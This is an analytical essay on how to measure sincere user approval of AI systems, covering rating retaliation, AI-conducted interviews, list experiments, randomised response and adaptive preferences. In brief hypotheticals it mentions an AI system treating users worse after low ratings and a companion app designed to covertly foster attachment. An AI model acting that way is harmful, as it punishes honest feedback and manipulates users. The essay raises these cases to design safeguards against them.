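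eBay changed the system in two steps. In 2007 it added detailed seller ratings, which let buyers give one to five stars for things like delivery time. Sellers saw only the averages, so they could not easily tell who had marked them down. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral ratings for buyers at all. That removed the threat, but it also meant that sellers could no longer use ratings to warn each other about buyers who didn't pay. In laboratory markets, Bolton and colleagues found that changing how feedback flows between traders can produce more accurate reputations, more trust and more efficient trade.

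Letting people withdraw feedback creates a different problem, because a seller can post a hostile rating and offer to withdraw it if the buyer withdraws theirs. Bolton and colleagues have since studied how traders exploit such options. An AI company that contacts unhappy users and invites them to "update" their ratings could put similar pressure on them, even if it only means to help.

Airbnb kept ratings in both directions but changed when reviews became visible. Before 2014, guests and hosts could read a review of themselves before writing their own. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) reports an experiment comparing this arrangement with one in which Airbnb hid each review until both sides had submitted theirs or two weeks had passed since checkout. Hiding reviews reduced both retaliation and the trading of favourable reviews, and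 average ratings fell as a result. People also wrote more reviews, partly because they were curious to see what the other side had written. Users of an AI system might likewise answer more surveys if they could see everyone's combined results afterwards.

Fradkin's *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* reports that, even with large samples, the researchers could not detect any effect of the new timing on market outcomes. The paper is about another Airbnb experiment, in which incentives brought in extra reviews. These reviews were more negative than the usual ones, yet they seemed less closely related to the quality of the stay. So an evaluator who redesigns a survey and gets lower scores can't assume that the new scores are more accurate.

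People may also rate someone too kindly even when they don't fear retaliation. Suppose a freelancing site asks employers to rate each worker publicly and to say privately whether they would hire that worker again. An employer who wouldn't might still give a good public rating to avoid hurting the worker's chances of finding other jobs. A large gap between the two answers would suggest that the public ratings are too generous.

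If the site then started to show the private answers on workers' profiles, combined so that a worker couldn't tell which employer gave which answer, employers would still have little reason to fear retaliation. But their answers could now hurt a worker's chances of getting hired, so they might become more generous in private too. Anonymity doesn't remove this pressure. A user may still give a high rating if they think a bad one will get a companion app shut down, or get the colleague who chose the office assistant into trouble.

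Users and AI systems can also evaluate each other, much as buyers and sellers did on the old eBay. This happens when an employer asks staff to rate an assistant and has the same assistant write reports on how their team works, even if the reports leave out names.

### When a company's AI asks about AI

Anthropic (2025) had its model Claude interview 1,250 professionals about using AI at work. The company used crowdwork platforms to recruit 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Researchers gave Claude the study's aims and their hypotheses about each group. Claude drafted the questions and staff edited them. Claude then held text interviews of 10 to 15 minutes and helped analyse the transcripts.

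On a seven-point scale, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more, and 99% said they would recommend the format. They may have been sincere, since many people enjoy a patient listener. But Anthropic acknowledges that people who knew an AI was interviewing them about AI may have answered differently than they would have to a human. A survey by another organisation, with some participants randomly assigned to a human interviewer, would show how much the AI interviewer affected the answers.

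Some answers did not match usage data. In the interviews, 65% of participants said they mainly worked together with AI, and 35% said they mainly handed tasks over to it. In Anthropic's earlier analysis of Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. Participants may have described their work in a flattering way, but the gap doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest, because the two samples contained different people and users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends.

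In the interviews, people did disclose things they hid elsewhere, apparently finding it easier to tell an AI interviewer than their colleagues. In the general sample, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker had kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI, and had told no one about their own working methods.

In the same month, Anthropic invited Claude users to a larger round of interviews, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 67% viewed AI positively. Anthropic notes that these were active users who already found AI worth using, and that Claude asked about their hopes before their worries. Even so, participants raised an average of 2.3 concerns each, and about 11% worried that AI is too agreeable. Some criticised Claude itself, so having an AI as the interviewer didn't silence everyone.

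Respondents in sub-Saharan Africa were more than twice as likely as those in North America to have no concerns (18% against 8%). Anthropic's suggested explanations include early adopters' enthusiasm and less experience of AI at work. The Bangalore study suggests another, that some people were deferring to a rich foreign company asking about its own industry. Anthropic could test this by running some interviews under the name of a local university.

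Qualitative researchers have questioned how much such interviews can contribute. They point out in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* (Social Science Space, 2026) that "qualitative" describes a study's purpose as well as its data.

Participants also had to decide how far to trust the company with their answers. For the December sessions, Anthropic promised not to add answers to Claude's memory or use them to personalise later chats. It keeps the interviews for up to five years, and staff who read them do not see participants' email addresses. But Claude could draw on a user's earlier conversations during the interview if the user had switched on memory.

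Anthropic's notice for sessions after 23 March 2026 doesn't repeat the promise about memory. This gives a cautious user less to rely on, though it isn't evidence that Claude remembers the answers. The company collects account data with the responses, may combine the responses with summaries of how people use Claude, and may share them with outside researchers or journalists, depending on what the participant chose. Its supplementary privacy policy also lets it use interview data to train models and enforce its rules. A user who wants to complain that Claude refuses reasonable requests might well leave out how they get around the refusals.

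### Designing the feedback channel

An evaluator can begin by asking users for their opinions outside the product. If someone else collects the answers, users of a companion app don't have to tell the companion that it bores them. But they can no longer point to the exact reply that annoyed them, and fewer will respond. If ratings still differ with the logo on the form, users are probably still thinking about who is asking.

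The company should also keep ratings out of the system's memory and make sure they can't affect the user's service, including its tone, message limits, price and any decision to suspend the account. This protects users from retaliation, even if it is accidental, as when a companion AI remembers a complaint and stays apologetic long afterward. The drawback is that the system can't learn from that user's rating how to do better. One solution is to let users correct the assistant during a task as usual and keep their ratings of the product separate.

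An outside tester can check this separation with pairs of identical accounts. In each pair, one account gives the system one star and the other gives it five, and both then send the same requests for several weeks. The separation has failed if the one-star accounts get shorter answers or more refusals on average, or if the system mentions the rating.

Waiting to ask for feedback helps when the operator's power over the user has an end date. A recruiter, for example, can wait until after the hiring decision to ask applicants about an AI interview. But by then applicants may have forgotten the details, and a fault that the recruiter could have fixed in a day will have affected everyone interviewed in the meantime. So the recruiter still needs a quick way for applicants to report faults.

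If some applicants rate the interview before the decision and others after it, lower ratings in the later group suggest that the earlier group was guarded. But rejected applicants may also give low ratings out of resentment, so lower ratings from those who got the job are better evidence. Even these may be lower because the new employees have started work and learned that the interview tested the wrong skills, rather than because they feel freer to be honest.

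Publishing only combined results helps protect individuals from a manager who wants to know who complained, but averages can still reveal individual ratings. Suppose ten people rate an assistant at an average of 4.2 stars, a total of 42. One of them leaves, the other nine repeat their ratings, and the next average is 4.44, a total of 40. The manager can work out that the person who left gave two stars. To prevent this, the evaluator can set a minimum group size and avoid publishing results for groups that differ by only a few people. A good test is to give someone the published figures and a staff list and see how many ratings they can recover.

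Averages also hide serious problems that affect small groups. If 395 employees give an assistant an average of 4.5 stars and five blind employees give it one star because they can't use it with their screen readers, the overall average is still 4.46. A collector who can read the individual answers could report the accessibility problem without naming anyone.

An independent body, such as a university, a union or a regulator, can protect users from a company that asks flattering questions, buries bad results or changes its privacy rules later. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) gives some idea of what this requires. Three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. The groups saw only combined results, and could publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information,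 accuracy and material that might help people break its rules.

The project was slow and expensive by an AI company's standards. Claude sorted the conversations into categories, and mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. Anthropic altered or removed categories that described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones and why. These changes affected less than 5% of each study. Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from Imperial College London.

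These groups studied usage, and the data stayed with Anthropic. An independent collector of ratings would do better to hold the raw answers itself, because otherwise users still have to trust the company. Its independence would be doubtful if it never published anything the company disliked, or if the company could end its funding after a bad report.

### Why users have to believe the promise

Even protections that work as intended may not change users' answers, because users respond according to what they think will happen to those answers. Suppose that 110 people in an office of 200 like the AI assistant and 90 don't. In a survey that records names, 60 of the 90 claim to like it, so approval is 85%. The employer then runs an anonymous survey. If everyone believes it is anonymous, approval falls to 55%. If only 20 of the 60 believe it, approval is 75%. If none of them do, approval stays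 at 85%.

That last result is dangerous because the employer sees no difference between the two surveys and concludes that nobody was afraid. The 60 might also skip the anonymous survey. Then 110 of the 140 replies (79%) are favourable, and the main sign of trouble is that 30% of the staff didn't answer.

Users are likely to doubt a promise of anonymity. In a survey published by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said that they trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That question wasn't about anonymity, but people with so little trust may also doubt a privacy notice. Small details can add to the doubt. An employee who gets a reminder saying "you have not yet completed the anonymous survey" will reasonably wonder how the sender knows.

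Bringing in an outsider doesn't always help. Dell and colleagues cite research in Kenya in which people admitted lying to interviewers from outside the community because they distrusted strangers' motives. Office staff might trust a familiar union representative more than an unfamiliar consultancy, particularly if management is paying the consultancy.

An evaluator can end the survey by asking respondents who they think will see their answers. Frightened people may give a safe answer to that too, so it helps if they can see how their answers are protected. Staff could all use one shared link with no login, or put paper forms in a box that a colleague of their choice opens. List experiments and randomised response require less trust, because even the person collecting the answers can't tell from a single reply what that respondent thinks.

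## Estimating how much stated approval is false

Even in a carefully designed survey, some frightened users will praise a system they dislike. An evaluator can still try to estimate the falsification rate, f, which is the share of all users who privately disapprove but state approval. Suppose 85% of a company's staff say they are satisfied with its AI assistant, but only 60% really are. If nobody pretends to dislike it, f is 25%. About three in ten of the favourable answers (25 out of every 85) are then false, although nobody can tell which ones.

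### Why consistency checks miss frightened users

One way to test ratings is to ask the same person again and see whether the answer changes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this idea to the ratings that developers use to train AI models. They sort ratings into four types:

- **Non-attitudes:** the person has no opinion but answers because the task requires an answer.
- **Constructed preferences:** the person forms an opinion on the spot, and might have formed another if something else had come to mind.
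- **Measurement artefacts:** the answer comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread question.
- **Genuine preferences:** the answer reflects a real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one.

To check whether a stated preference is genuine, an evaluator can repeat the question later, reword it, change the order of the options or ask several questions about the same value. If the preference is genuine, the answers should be consistent.

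Many ratings change when the same person rates nearly the same thing again. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. In 20% of the pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful requests are, one person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of it.

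These errors don't simply cancel out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. They leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

Fear, by contrast, can produce consistent answers. An employee who gives the assistant five stars to stay out of trouble will give it five stars next month too, however the survey words the question. This employee would pass all the checks and count as having a genuine preference. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which can't detect people who misunderstand a rating criterion but apply their own version of it consistently.

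Filtering out inconsistent answers can make estimates of approval less accurate. Suppose an employer surveys 100 people twice. Sixty like the assistant and say so both times. Of the 40 who dislike it, 20 praise it both times, 10 criticise it both times, and 10 praise it once and criticise it once. Average approval is 85%. If the employer drops the 10 people who changed their answers, approval rises to 89%, further from the true 60%, because half of the dropped answers were honest criticism.

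Consistency checks are still worth running first because they can help identify people who have no opinion of the assistant and so have nothing to hide. But to estimate how many people are hiding an opinion, the evaluator needs a question that people can answer honestly without putting themselves at risk.

### How a list experiment works

A list experiment hides each person's answer in a count. Suppose the company randomly splits 1,000 employees into two groups of 500. One group sees these four statements:

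- I prefer meetings in the morning.
- I prefer meetings in the afternoon.
- I would like the office to be warmer.
- I like to work with music on.

Each person reports how many of the statements they agree with, but not which ones. The average is 2.1. The other group sees the same four statements plus a fifth, "I am satisfied with the assistant", and its average is 2.7. Because the company formed the groups at random, their answers to the four neutral statements should be about the same. The extra 0.6 must then come from the fifth statement, so about 60% of employees agree with it. When asked directly, 85% say they are satisfied, so the estimate of f is 25%.

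If someone in the second group answers "3", nobody reading the reply can tell whether that person is satisfied with the assistant, because all three agreements could be with the neutral statements.

This privacy costs a lot of precision. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 percentage points. True approval could therefore be anywhere from about 48% to 72%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about 2 points. Using typical figures from past studies, Blair and colleagues calculated that a list experiment is about 14 times more variable than a direct question. It would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

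Two changes to the design can make the estimate more precise. In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists with different neutral statements, and the statement about the assistant appears in only one of them, chosen at random. This roughly halves the variance, as doubling the sample would. Including neutral statements that tend to offset each other, like the two about meetings, also makes the counts vary less, because most people will agree with exactly one of them.

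### What the estimate assumes

A list experiment gives the right answer on average only if the fifth statement doesn't change how people respond to the other four and people count the fifth statement honestly.

People have a reason to break the second rule when their count would reveal their opinion. An employee who dislikes the assistant and agrees with none of the neutral statements would have to answer "0", and the employer would then know they are dissatisfied. If they answer "1" instead, the estimate of approval goes up. The risky answer is zero in a survey about approval, whereas in a survey about drug use it is the highest count, which amounts to a confession. The two statements about meetings also make this problem less common, since few people will disagree with both.

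An AI system's records may reveal how a user would answer the neutral statements. A calendar assistant's records, for example, may show whether someone prefers morning meetings. If the system can infer a person's answers to all four neutral statements, it can subtract the number they agree with from their total and work out their answer to the fifth. An evaluator should therefore choose neutral statements about things that don't appear in the system's records, and keep the individual counts away from the system and its operator.

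A list experiment, like other forms of anonymity, doesn't correct for people who can't admit a bad experience to themselves, or who overstate their count to protect a companion app from being shut down.

### Randomised response

Another method, randomised response, uses chance to give people cover. Each employee privately rolls a die before answering "Are you satisfied with the assistant?" Those who roll a 1 must say yes, those who roll a 6 must say no, and everyone else answers truthfully. If π is the true share of satisfied employees, then

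P(yes) = 1/6 + (4/6)π.

If 56.7% say yes, the evaluator subtracts the 16.7% who had to say yes and divides the remaining 40% by two-thirds, which gives 60%. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 5 points, much smaller than the list experiment's 12 points.

However, this only partly protects the employee. A manager who knew the overall figures would start by giving any employee a 40% chance of being dissatisfied, and should raise that to 77% after seeing the employee answer "no", because most people who say no mean it. Forcing more of the answers would protect employees better but make the estimate less precise.

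The method also requires people to give the answer the die dictates. An employee who likes the assistant and rolls a 6 may not want to say no, because it looks like a complaint. If half of those who roll a 6 say yes instead, the share of yes answers rises from 56.7% to 65%, and the evaluator wrongly estimates approval at 72.5%. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which fewer than 23% of respondents trusted the method to keep their answers fully anonymous, although more than 79% said they had completely understood the instructions.

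The system under evaluation must never roll the die. If an assistant generates the random number in its chat window, that number can be used to tell which employees had to say no and which chose to, so the method doesn't protect them. Even if the software discards the number, employees can't check that it has. They can avoid this problem by rolling a physical die at home.

Some versions of randomized response, such as the crosswise method, don't require a die. In the crosswise method, people say only whether their answers to two questions are the same or different. One question might be whether they are satisfied with the assistant, and the other whether their mother's birthday falls between January and March. The evaluator knows roughly how common such birthdays are and can use that to estimate the share of users who are satisfied. The system must not know a user's answer to the second question,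 or it could work out their answer to the first. The birthday question would therefore be a poor choice for users who have told the assistant when their mother's birthday is.

### How much people overstate support for those in power

Political scientists have used list experiments to estimate how many people sincerely support governments that can punish them. In early 2015, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had very high approval ratings in opinion polls. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) estimated his support at about 80%, within ten points of the direct answers. In one of the paper's surveys, people shown a list of three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and people shown the same list with Putin added supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81% supported Putin, compared with 86% when the researchers asked directly. Across the two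 surveys and two sets of names, the average gap was about 7 points.

Researchers have found larger gaps in China. In two online surveys in June and November 2020, each of about 2,000 people, support for the leadership and the government was mostly around 90% or higher when people were asked directly. The list estimates ranged from just over 50% to about 70%, depending on the question. The researchers regarded even these as upper limits, since some respondents may have feared online surveillance and answered the lists cautiously too.

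The size of the gap depends on who or what is being judged. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 people in China online in 2018. They found that 90.4% said they trusted the central government, against a list estimate of 76.7%. For local government, the figures were 72.3% and 67%. The gap was largest, at 22.6 points, for the removal of the presidential term limit, which happened only weeks before the survey began. People with high incomes overstated their trust in both levels of government, as Nicholson and Huang had expected, because they have more to lose. People with low incomes didn't. Employees who have done well under the manager who introduced the assistant may likewise overstate their approval of it.

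False approval can also mislead people about what causes approval. In *The shadow of social desirability bias*, Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) compared two large face-to-face surveys in China. When asked directly, 37.8% of people said they trusted local officials, while the survey that used a list gave an estimate of 23.4%. The surveys took place a year apart and used different scales, so some of the gap may have other causes. But in the direct survey, people who received health insurance or a pension were more likely to say they trusted officials, and in the list survey that link disappeared.

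A company could make the same mistake if it found that employees who had taken its AI training course reported being more satisfied with the assistant. If managers chose who took the course and later asked how it had gone, those employees may simply have had more reason to sound pleased.

China and Russia are extreme cases. Blair and colleagues reviewed three decades of list experiments on many topics, with 264 comparisons to direct questions. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points. A positive number means that more people agreed when asked directly than in the list experiment.

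| Topic | Comparisons | Average gap | 95% range for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 21 | +14 | +7 to +21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Having voted | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Selling one's vote | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +4 | −2 to +9 |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| All answers that researchers expected people to overstate | 68 | +12 | +8 to +15 |
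| All answers that researchers expected people to understate | 196 | −4 | −5 to −2 |

The article's text misstated some of these results. The *Errata* lists eleven corrections, but none affects the article's table of results or its conclusions.

People might overstate their praise for a powerful system, so the 12-point average is a better starting point for an evaluator than the 4-point one. It is still only a rough guide. Blair and colleagues estimated that the true bias in stated support for an authoritarian regime could plausibly be anywhere from −14 to +42 points in a new setting. I expect the bias in most workplaces to be below the 14-point average for such regimes, because an employer can't imprison anyone for a bad review, but it might not be at a benefits agency that can cut off someone's income.

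### Whether the list itself creates the gap

All these figures are accurate only if the gap between direct and list answers comes entirely from people hiding their views. But some of it may come from people undercounting on longer lists. Researchers check for this with a placebo list, which adds an item that nobody has a reason to lie about.

In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) repeated their Russian study between 2020 and 2022 and found much larger gaps than before, of 9 to 23 points in the 2020–21 surveys. The increase may not mean that fear had grown, because they found a similar gap for Fidel Castro, the former leader of Cuba, and they assumed Russians had little reason to hide what they thought of him. In March 2021, 56% said directly that they supported Castro, while the list estimate was 34%. The gap for Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader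 who died in 1982, was also 22 points.

In June 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, researchers tried two kinds of list. One contained only politicians, and the other included a politician among everyday statements, such as one about reading newspapers.

| List used in June 2022 | Gap for Putin | Gap for Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Other politicians | 21 points | 14 points |
| Everyday statements | 29 points | 31 points |

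If undercounting affects both men equally, subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's leaves 7 points of possible falsification with the first list and none with the second. Frye and colleagues concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they couldn't rule out some false support.

This casts some doubt on the larger Chinese estimates of 20 to 35 points, since asking Russians about Castro produced gaps of about that size even though fear had no obvious role. It doesn't show that the Chinese gaps are artificial, because Chinese respondents may count more carefully, and any who distrusted the list would have made the gap look too small.

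An employer could use its calendar app as a placebo, provided nobody minds criticising it. Suppose 80% of staff say directly that they are satisfied with the app, but the list estimate is 65%. Undercounting seems to account for about 15 points. Subtracting these from the assistant's 25-point gap would leave an f of about 10%. But each list adds error, and with 500 people per group, the margin of error on that 10% is about 18 points, so the employer couldn't be confident that anyone was lying.

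Different kinds of carelessness have different effects. Kuhn and Vivyan (2021), in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, express this as

expected estimate = (1 − λ)π + λd.

Here λ is the share of people who answer the list carelessly, π is the true share who agree with the sensitive statement, and d is the difference between the two groups' average counts among careless people. The formula assumes that careless people are as likely as others to agree with the statement.

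Suppose 85% of staff really are satisfied, so nobody is lying. Careless people who pick a number at random will average 2 on the four-statement list and 2.5 on the five-statement list, so d is 0.5. If 20% of staff do this, the estimate is 78%, a false gap of 7 points. To bring the estimate down to 60%, more than 70% of staff would have to answer at random, which is hard to believe. But if careless people give the same number whichever list they see, d is zero, and only about 29% of staff need to be careless to produce the whole 25-point gap.

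### Testing the methods against known answers

A better test is to ask about something that official records can confirm. Kuhn and Vivyan did this with voting records after the 2017 general elections in New Zealand and Britain. In both New Zealand and London, the list experiments gave higher estimates of non-voting than direct questions did. The estimates were higher because the counts wrongly made some people who had voted look like non-voters. The lists hadn't made non-voters any more honest, although most researchers would have taken the higher estimates as a sign that the lists had worked. Overall, the lists were less accurate than the direct questions, and the standard statistical checks had not revealed the problem.

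*Lies in disguise* (Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent, 2025) reports a similar result for tax evasion, where honesty could be expensive. The study surveyed 3,383 businesses in Kampala, Uganda, over two rounds and compared their answers with tax records. List experiments, randomised response, direct questions and a method that pays people for honest answers gave very different estimates of how many firms were evading tax, but all four were about equally accurate at separating evaders from the rest. The indirect methods caught some extra evaders but also wrongly counted honest firms as evaders. Making the questions even slightly more complex led to many more mistakes.

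Direct questions also worked poorly in the Ugandan study, where about 85% of the tax evaders denied evading tax, according to Bursztyn and colleagues. In their 2025 review, they knew of only these two projects that had checked list experiments against individual records, and both found problems. More studies have checked randomised response in this way, and its accuracy varied widely. It can even produce impossible negative estimates when enough people get the instructions wrong.

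Two differences matter when applying these results to approval. Non-voters in London risked embarrassment at most. Kuhn and Vivyan expect list experiments to do better when the topic is more sensitive or more people have something to hide, and both could be true of an unpopular system that controls people's pay. But private opinions, unlike voting and paying tax, leave no records that an evaluator could use to check whether a list experiment about an AI assistant has worked, so placebo lists matter more.

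### When the methods are worth the cost

Blair and colleagues calculated how far off direct answers must be before a list experiment is likely to come closer to the truth. The corrected thresholds in the *Errata* are 5.6 points for a sample of 1,000 people and 3.9 points for a sample of 2,000. These thresholds assume that everyone follows the instructions, so in practice the bias would have to be larger.

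With 1,000 people, the bias must be about 16 points for a study to have an 80% chance of showing that people are hiding their views. Many researchers have used samples that were too small. In 98 of 264 comparisons, a direct question would probably have given a more accurate estimate.

A list experiment is useless in an office of 200 people, because its margin of error would be about 28 points. The employer would do better to spend the money on a survey that staff believe is anonymous. A general chatbot has enough users, but most of them have little reason to lie about it. The method is best suited to systems that have power over thousands of people, such as a benefits agency's claims assistant or software that a large employer uses to set shifts. Even there, an evaluator might use an indirect method only once or twice a year, to check a cheaper regular survey.

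Indirect questions can also protect respondents. If an agency might punish claimants who criticise its software, an evaluator may prefer a rough estimate of disapproval to a list of critics that could leak.

An evaluator who goes ahead should give people a practice question, keep the lists short and test them on a small group first. It also helps to ask some people directly about the neutral statements, to see how often a count of zero would expose someone. The evaluator should report f as a range, with and without the placebo correction, because later decisions about how far to discount praise will depend on f.

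The list experiments and randomised-response studies described here were about politicians, governments, voting, crime and tax, and none measured approval of an AI system. Their figures can be used as a guide to what to look for, but not as a value of f for a workplace assistant or a companion app. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of AI, but they tested whether people were consistent rather than whether they were afraid.

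If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, a study of AI users would need about 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point gap, the average for authoritarian regimes. Showing that the gap was 14 points larger than a placebo's would take about 3,200. A university or trade union could recruit them from many companies that require staff to use an AI assistant, and ask each person about both the assistant and the calendar app. It could also recruit people who are free to stop using their assistant. If the gap were about the same in both groups, compulsion would probably not be the reason people overstate their approval.

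## Deciding whether sincere but adapted approval should count

The employee who came to like the AI assistant after the company retired the old software isn't hiding anything, so a secret ballot or a list experiment would show the same satisfaction as an open survey. The evaluator has to decide whether approval formed this way is evidence that the assistant is good for the employee. Philosophers have debated such preferences since the 1980s, mostly in relation to poverty, sexism and disability.

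### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fable to introduce the idea of adaptive preferences. He was criticising utilitarianism, the theory that society should choose whatever gives people the most welfare. Many economists measure welfare by how far people get what they want. In the title chapter, *Sour grapes* (reissued 2016), Elster asks why people's wants should decide what society chooses when a lack of options may have shaped those wants. A utilitarian who measures welfare by wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, even though he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them.

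In a preface to Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton separates two problems. The first is that if people's desires adjusted to anything, every policy would satisfy them equally well, so no one could use those desires to choose between policies. The second is that it seems wrong to say the fox is as well off without the grapes as with them. A company buying an AI assistant faces the first problem if its staff will come to like whichever one it installs, because it then can't use their later satisfaction to decide which one to buy.

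According to Elster, people adapt their preferences without noticing. He contrasted this with character planning, in which people notice the limits on their options and deliberately learn to want what they can have, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) collects the other differences that Elster mentioned. People who adapt tend to belittle what they can't have and often adapt more than their situation requires, while people who plan their character tend to find more to value in what they do have.

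An employee who has adapted and a colleague who has planned would both give the assistant five stars. The first might say that the old software was always terrible. The second might say that it handled tables better, but since it wasn't coming back, they took a course and learned to enjoy the assistant.

### Contentment with very little

The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar worry about poverty. People who have been deprived for a long time often stop wanting what they have no hope of getting, because constant disappointment is hard to live with. One of his examples was a health survey near Calcutta in the year after the Bengal famine of 1943. Nearly half the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. A government that relied on these answers would have sent its doctors to the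 widowers. Sen proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned this idea into a list of ten central capabilities, which include bodily health, thought and imagination, emotional attachment, planning one's own life, play, and living with and for others. She argued that a just society owes everyone a minimum level of each, even people who are content without it. People remain free not to use a capability, as when someone with plenty of food decides to fast.

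An evaluator could use such a list to look beyond satisfaction and check whether a user who loves a companion app still has people to see, or whether an employee who loves an assistant can still do the job during an outage. But whoever writes the list decides what matters, and may be wrong about the people it covers.

Serene Khader tried to avoid that mistake. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Khader's 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader objected to portraying women in poor countries as mere victims of backward cultures. These women often make reasonable choices from the few options they have. Khader therefore defined the troubling preferences as those that get in the way of a minimally good life, that people form in bad conditions, and that they would probably give up in better ones.

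Even then, Khader wanted development workers to treat the definition as a reason to talk with the person, find out what the preference does for them, and work out any changes together. A woman who eats last and least may be protecting her standing in a household she can't afford to leave, and a lecture on nutrition wouldn't change that. An app developer who thinks a user is too attached to an AI companion could likewise start by asking what the user gets from it.

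### The argument for discounting adapted approval

Applied to an AI system, the case for giving less weight to adapted approval runs as follows.

1. The user approves of the system because their other options were limited.
2. A preference caused by limited options does not show what is good for the person who has it.
3. The user's approval is therefore weak evidence that the system benefits them.

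A hypothetical example shows what "weak evidence" means. Suppose 100 employees can choose their own software, and an assistant benefits 50 of them. Forty of those 50 approve of it, as do 10 of the other 50, so there is an 80% chance that an employee who approves benefits from it (40 out of 50). In another office, the assistant also benefits 50 of 100 employees, but nobody has an alternative and most people have grown used to it. There, 45 of the 50 who benefit approve, as do 40 of the 50 who don't. The chance that an employee who approves benefits is only 53% (45 out of 85), barely above the 50% chance for an employee picked at random.

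The evaluator learns very little from the approval in the second office, but it isn't evidence that the assistant is doing harm. Half of the employees there benefit from the assistant, just as in the first office.

### Whether limited options caused the approval

It is often hard to tell whether someone's approval has adapted. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, points out that a preference is always for one thing over another. In one example, a teenager wants to be a composer, finds that she lacks the talent and studies philosophy. If she always ranked philosophy above law and still does, that preference has not adapted. Her preference is adaptive only if she now says she would choose philosophy even if she could become a great composer.

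Satisfaction surveys rarely specify what users should compare the assistant with. An employee who gives it five stars may mean that it is better than doing the work by hand, which is probably true and no reason to give the rating less weight. Only a preference for the assistant over the old software could be sour grapes, because the company took that software away.

Approval is also harder to interpret when switching would take a lot of effort. A fox who learns that climbing to the grapes would exhaust him can sensibly give up without deciding that they are sour. Likewise, an employee may prefer to keep the assistant because switching back would mean retraining the whole team, and may be right that the effort isn't worthwhile.

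People can also be content without their preferences having adapted. Enoch cites research, described by the philosopher Peter Railton, on people with colostomies, which divert waste into a bag outside the body. Those with permanent colostomies were happier than they had expected to be, and happier than those with temporary ones, but they would still rather have lived without one. A satisfaction score would miss that preference.

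With AI, the system itself is another possible cause. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form preferences partly by interacting with technology, so an AI system can help create the preferences that developers then use to judge it. They cite evidence that people value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference already. An employee's liking for the assistant may therefore come from losing the old software, picking the assistant in a trial, or learning to use it well. The last is a good reason to like a tool, but the rating is the same in each case, so the evaluator would need a trial with a real alternative to tell the causes apart.

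### Whether the history of a preference matters

A preference caused by limited options may still be a good guide to what benefits the person. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has argued that many adaptive preferences are entirely rational and worth pursuing, and that people's own appraisal of them separates the good ones from the bad. For example, someone who moves inland and has to give up sailing might come to love climbing. It would be odd to tell them that climbing can't be good for them because they took it up only when they could no longer sail.

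By that standard, an evaluator should accept the approval of an employee who knows how they came to like the assistant and is glad that they did. But people's appraisals of their own desires can adapt too. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing taught her to want to obey. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't feel that way. Her considered opinion of her desires may be less trustworthy than her dislike of washing the dishes.

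Colburn's own view is that adaptive preferences are a problem because they come from covert influence. An influence is covert if it can explain a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. Suppose a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience wants ice cream at the interval. If audience members found out, they would either think of another reason to want it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the hidden pictures would no longer be the whole explanation. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows he believes it only because he can't reach them.

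This objection doesn't apply to everything unconscious. People don't consciously decide to feel hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks those feelings take away their autonomy. The objection can also help in thinking about AI products. Suppose a companion app pauses before replying because its designers found that users take the pause for thoughtfulness and grow fonder of the app. A user who says "it really considers what I tell it" is giving a reason that has nothing to do with why they like it.

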